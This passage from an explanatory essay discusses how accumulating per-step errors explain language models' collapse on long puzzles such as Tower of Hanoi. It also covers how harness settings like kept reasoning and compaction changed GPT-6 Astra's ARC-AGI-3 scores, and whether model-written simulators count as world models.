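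If a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, its success rate falls from 73 per cent with five disks to 8 per cent with eight, which would look like a collapse on a graph. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, a slight gain in accuracy per step greatly extends the length of task that an already reliable model can finish. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from about 69 to about 693.

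*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on Tower of Hanoi. Every puzzle had ten disks, but the number of moves the model had to produce varied. The disks were labelled in random order so that memorized solutions would not help. Accuracy collapsed as it had in the Apple study, and the fall matched what small random errors would produce as they accumulated.

Shojaee and colleagues argue against a related explanation, that the models failed because the software picks each token partly at random. They reran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most probable token can still make an occasional wrong move, and those errors would add up in the same way.

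But the simplest version of the formula does not fit all their results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first error around move 40 at every puzzle size, it should have finished the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it solved those almost perfectly. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. Its reliability per move evidently depended on puzzle size, perhaps because a larger stack is harder to track. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that models' accuracy per step changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct themselves.

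The formula also doesn't explain River Crossing, in which Claude could produce only about four valid moves. In Tower of Hanoi the method determines every move, while in River Crossing the player has to search among several possible crossings and check each one against the rule about agents, so a "step" takes a different amount of work in each puzzle. The decline in reasoning near the point of collapse also needs a separate explanation, and Lawsen's suggestion that models give up on long lists is at least plausible.

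For puzzles with a changed rule, researchers should compare reliability per step as well as scores. Suppose a model scores 82 per cent on a familiar ten-step task and 40 per cent on a twenty-step task with a changed rule. If errors are independent, its error rate per step has risen from about 2 to 4.5 per cent, since the twentieth root of 0.4 is about 0.955. Length then explains part of the gap, but the new rule has also made each step harder. Testing the model on a familiar twenty-step task would check this without assuming independent errors.

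Another way to remove the effect of length is to ask for one move at a time. *LEAD* (2026) compares solving a puzzle in one long answer with solving it in separate steps. At each step, the model sees only the current position and gives one move and the position that results. A tester can then see whether the model chose a bad move or updated the board wrongly. On a toroidal board, the second kind of error would be more direct evidence that the model mishandles the joined edges.

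Splitting a task this way can also make very long solutions possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes just over a million moves. It had language models handle single moves and vote on each one. A model working alone would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. Language models can therefore carry out the method for far longer than the collapse suggested, at least when the surrounding system catches their errors. The result doesn't show that a single model could keep track of twenty disks by itself.

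### Games without instructions

The most recent dispute involves a score that seemed too high on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games played on grids of coloured cells. The model has to work out both the rules and the goal by choosing actions and seeing how the grid changes, much as models had to discover hidden laws in the tests with invented physics. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games in March, people could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

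The score compares the number of actions a model uses with the number people needed, so it is not the share of games solved. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, took the human number from the median player who completed each level, so someone who gives up or explores a lot scores well below 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

The models struggled partly because of limits on their memory. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The setup also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

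OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the model's private reasoning and, when the record grew too long, replaced earlier material with a summary, a method called "compaction". With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with both setups on games outside the public set. The standard setup let the model carry forward notes it chose to write. The adapted setup also preserved its private reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores below, in per cent.

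| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported only the 99.9 per cent score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credited the difference to the harness, the software around the model. Both accounts are incomplete. The adapted setup did not supply any rules, goals or game-playing program, so the model must have worked those out. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games with similar settings, so the settings alone could not have produced a nearly perfect score.

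Still, the 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's best scores is real. The standard setup requires a model to decide what it will need later and write it down. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to do this. The skill is useful, but failing at it is different from failing to understand a game. The human players did not face this problem, because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

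In the table, GPT-6 Astra did better on the standard setup with no private reasoning than with a little, which supports this reading. ARC Prize does not explain the result. A model that reasons privately may leave more of its understanding in the reasoning that the setup throws away, and a little reasoning may not make up for that loss.

The notes are evidence about how the model played. GPT-6 Astra developed a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of actions and its unfinished plans. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, load and direction. With the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels it completed. A system that tried moves at random and tracked nothing could hardly have done that.

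The scores are weaker evidence about games of other kinds. ARC Prize notes that the games always respond to an action in the same way and have fixed goals. *ARC-AGI-3* also warns that developers' training data had increasingly targeted earlier tests in the series. Newer models may have learned from similar games what such games are usually like, even if the test games were not in their training data.

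### When the model writes its own simulator

ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, in which the model could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize describes these results as the "combined performance of the model and its tools", because the human players had no such help.

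One view is that a model that writes and runs a simulator must have a world model, because it has to understand the rules before it can write them down. To simulate a toroidal board, a program has to specify exactly which square follows h4, and a model that only recited ordinary chess would get this wrong. Nobody told GPT-6 Astra the rules of the maze game, so it had to infer them before it could put them into code. Webb and colleagues make a similar case for GPT-4's alphabet programs. They argue that people often turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar numerical one when they reason by analogy, and GPT-4 did this unprompted.

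The opposite answer is that the program does the simulating. It stores the positions and applies the rules thousands of times without error, which is what the model had trouble doing. Shojaee and colleagues banned tools from their puzzles for this reason. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which a student who hands the problem to a computer gets the right answer but shows the teacher little. They also cite the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person follows written instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

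The strength of each answer depends on where the program came from. A model could recite a whole program for Tower of Hanoi, so producing one is weak evidence of understanding. It could not do this for a newly invented game, though parts of the program might still come from habit. For example, GPT-4's alphabet program moved a letter along the list using arithmetic that wraps round from the last letter to the first, a common precaution among programmers, although the puzzle did not specify that the alphabet joins up at its ends. The wrapping did not affect that answer, but the same habit would be wrong on an ordinary chessboard and right on a toroidal one, whether or not the model had considered the edges.

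A correct program also doesn't guarantee that the model understands it. In five of Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs in the DiscoverPhysics tests, the final program did not match the model's own explanation of the law. A model may also describe a rule correctly but make an error when programming it.

Whether the simulator counts as a world model therefore depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model together with its programs, a working simulator qualifies, because the code holds the rules and the computer's memory holds the state. If the system is the network alone, the simulator shows at most that the network could represent the rules, and leaves open whether the network could track a position for more than a few moves. The first definition suits someone asking whether an AI agent can plan in a strange setting, and the second suits someone asking what training on text has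 produced inside the network.

A tester can get some evidence on the second question without taking the tools away. Before the program runs, the tester could ask the model to predict the results of a few short sequences of moves, including some that cross an edge. The tester could then change one rule, such as joining the top and bottom edges with a twist, and ask which line of the program must change and which earlier predictions no longer hold. A model that had copied a familiar program might run it perfectly and still get both answers wrong.
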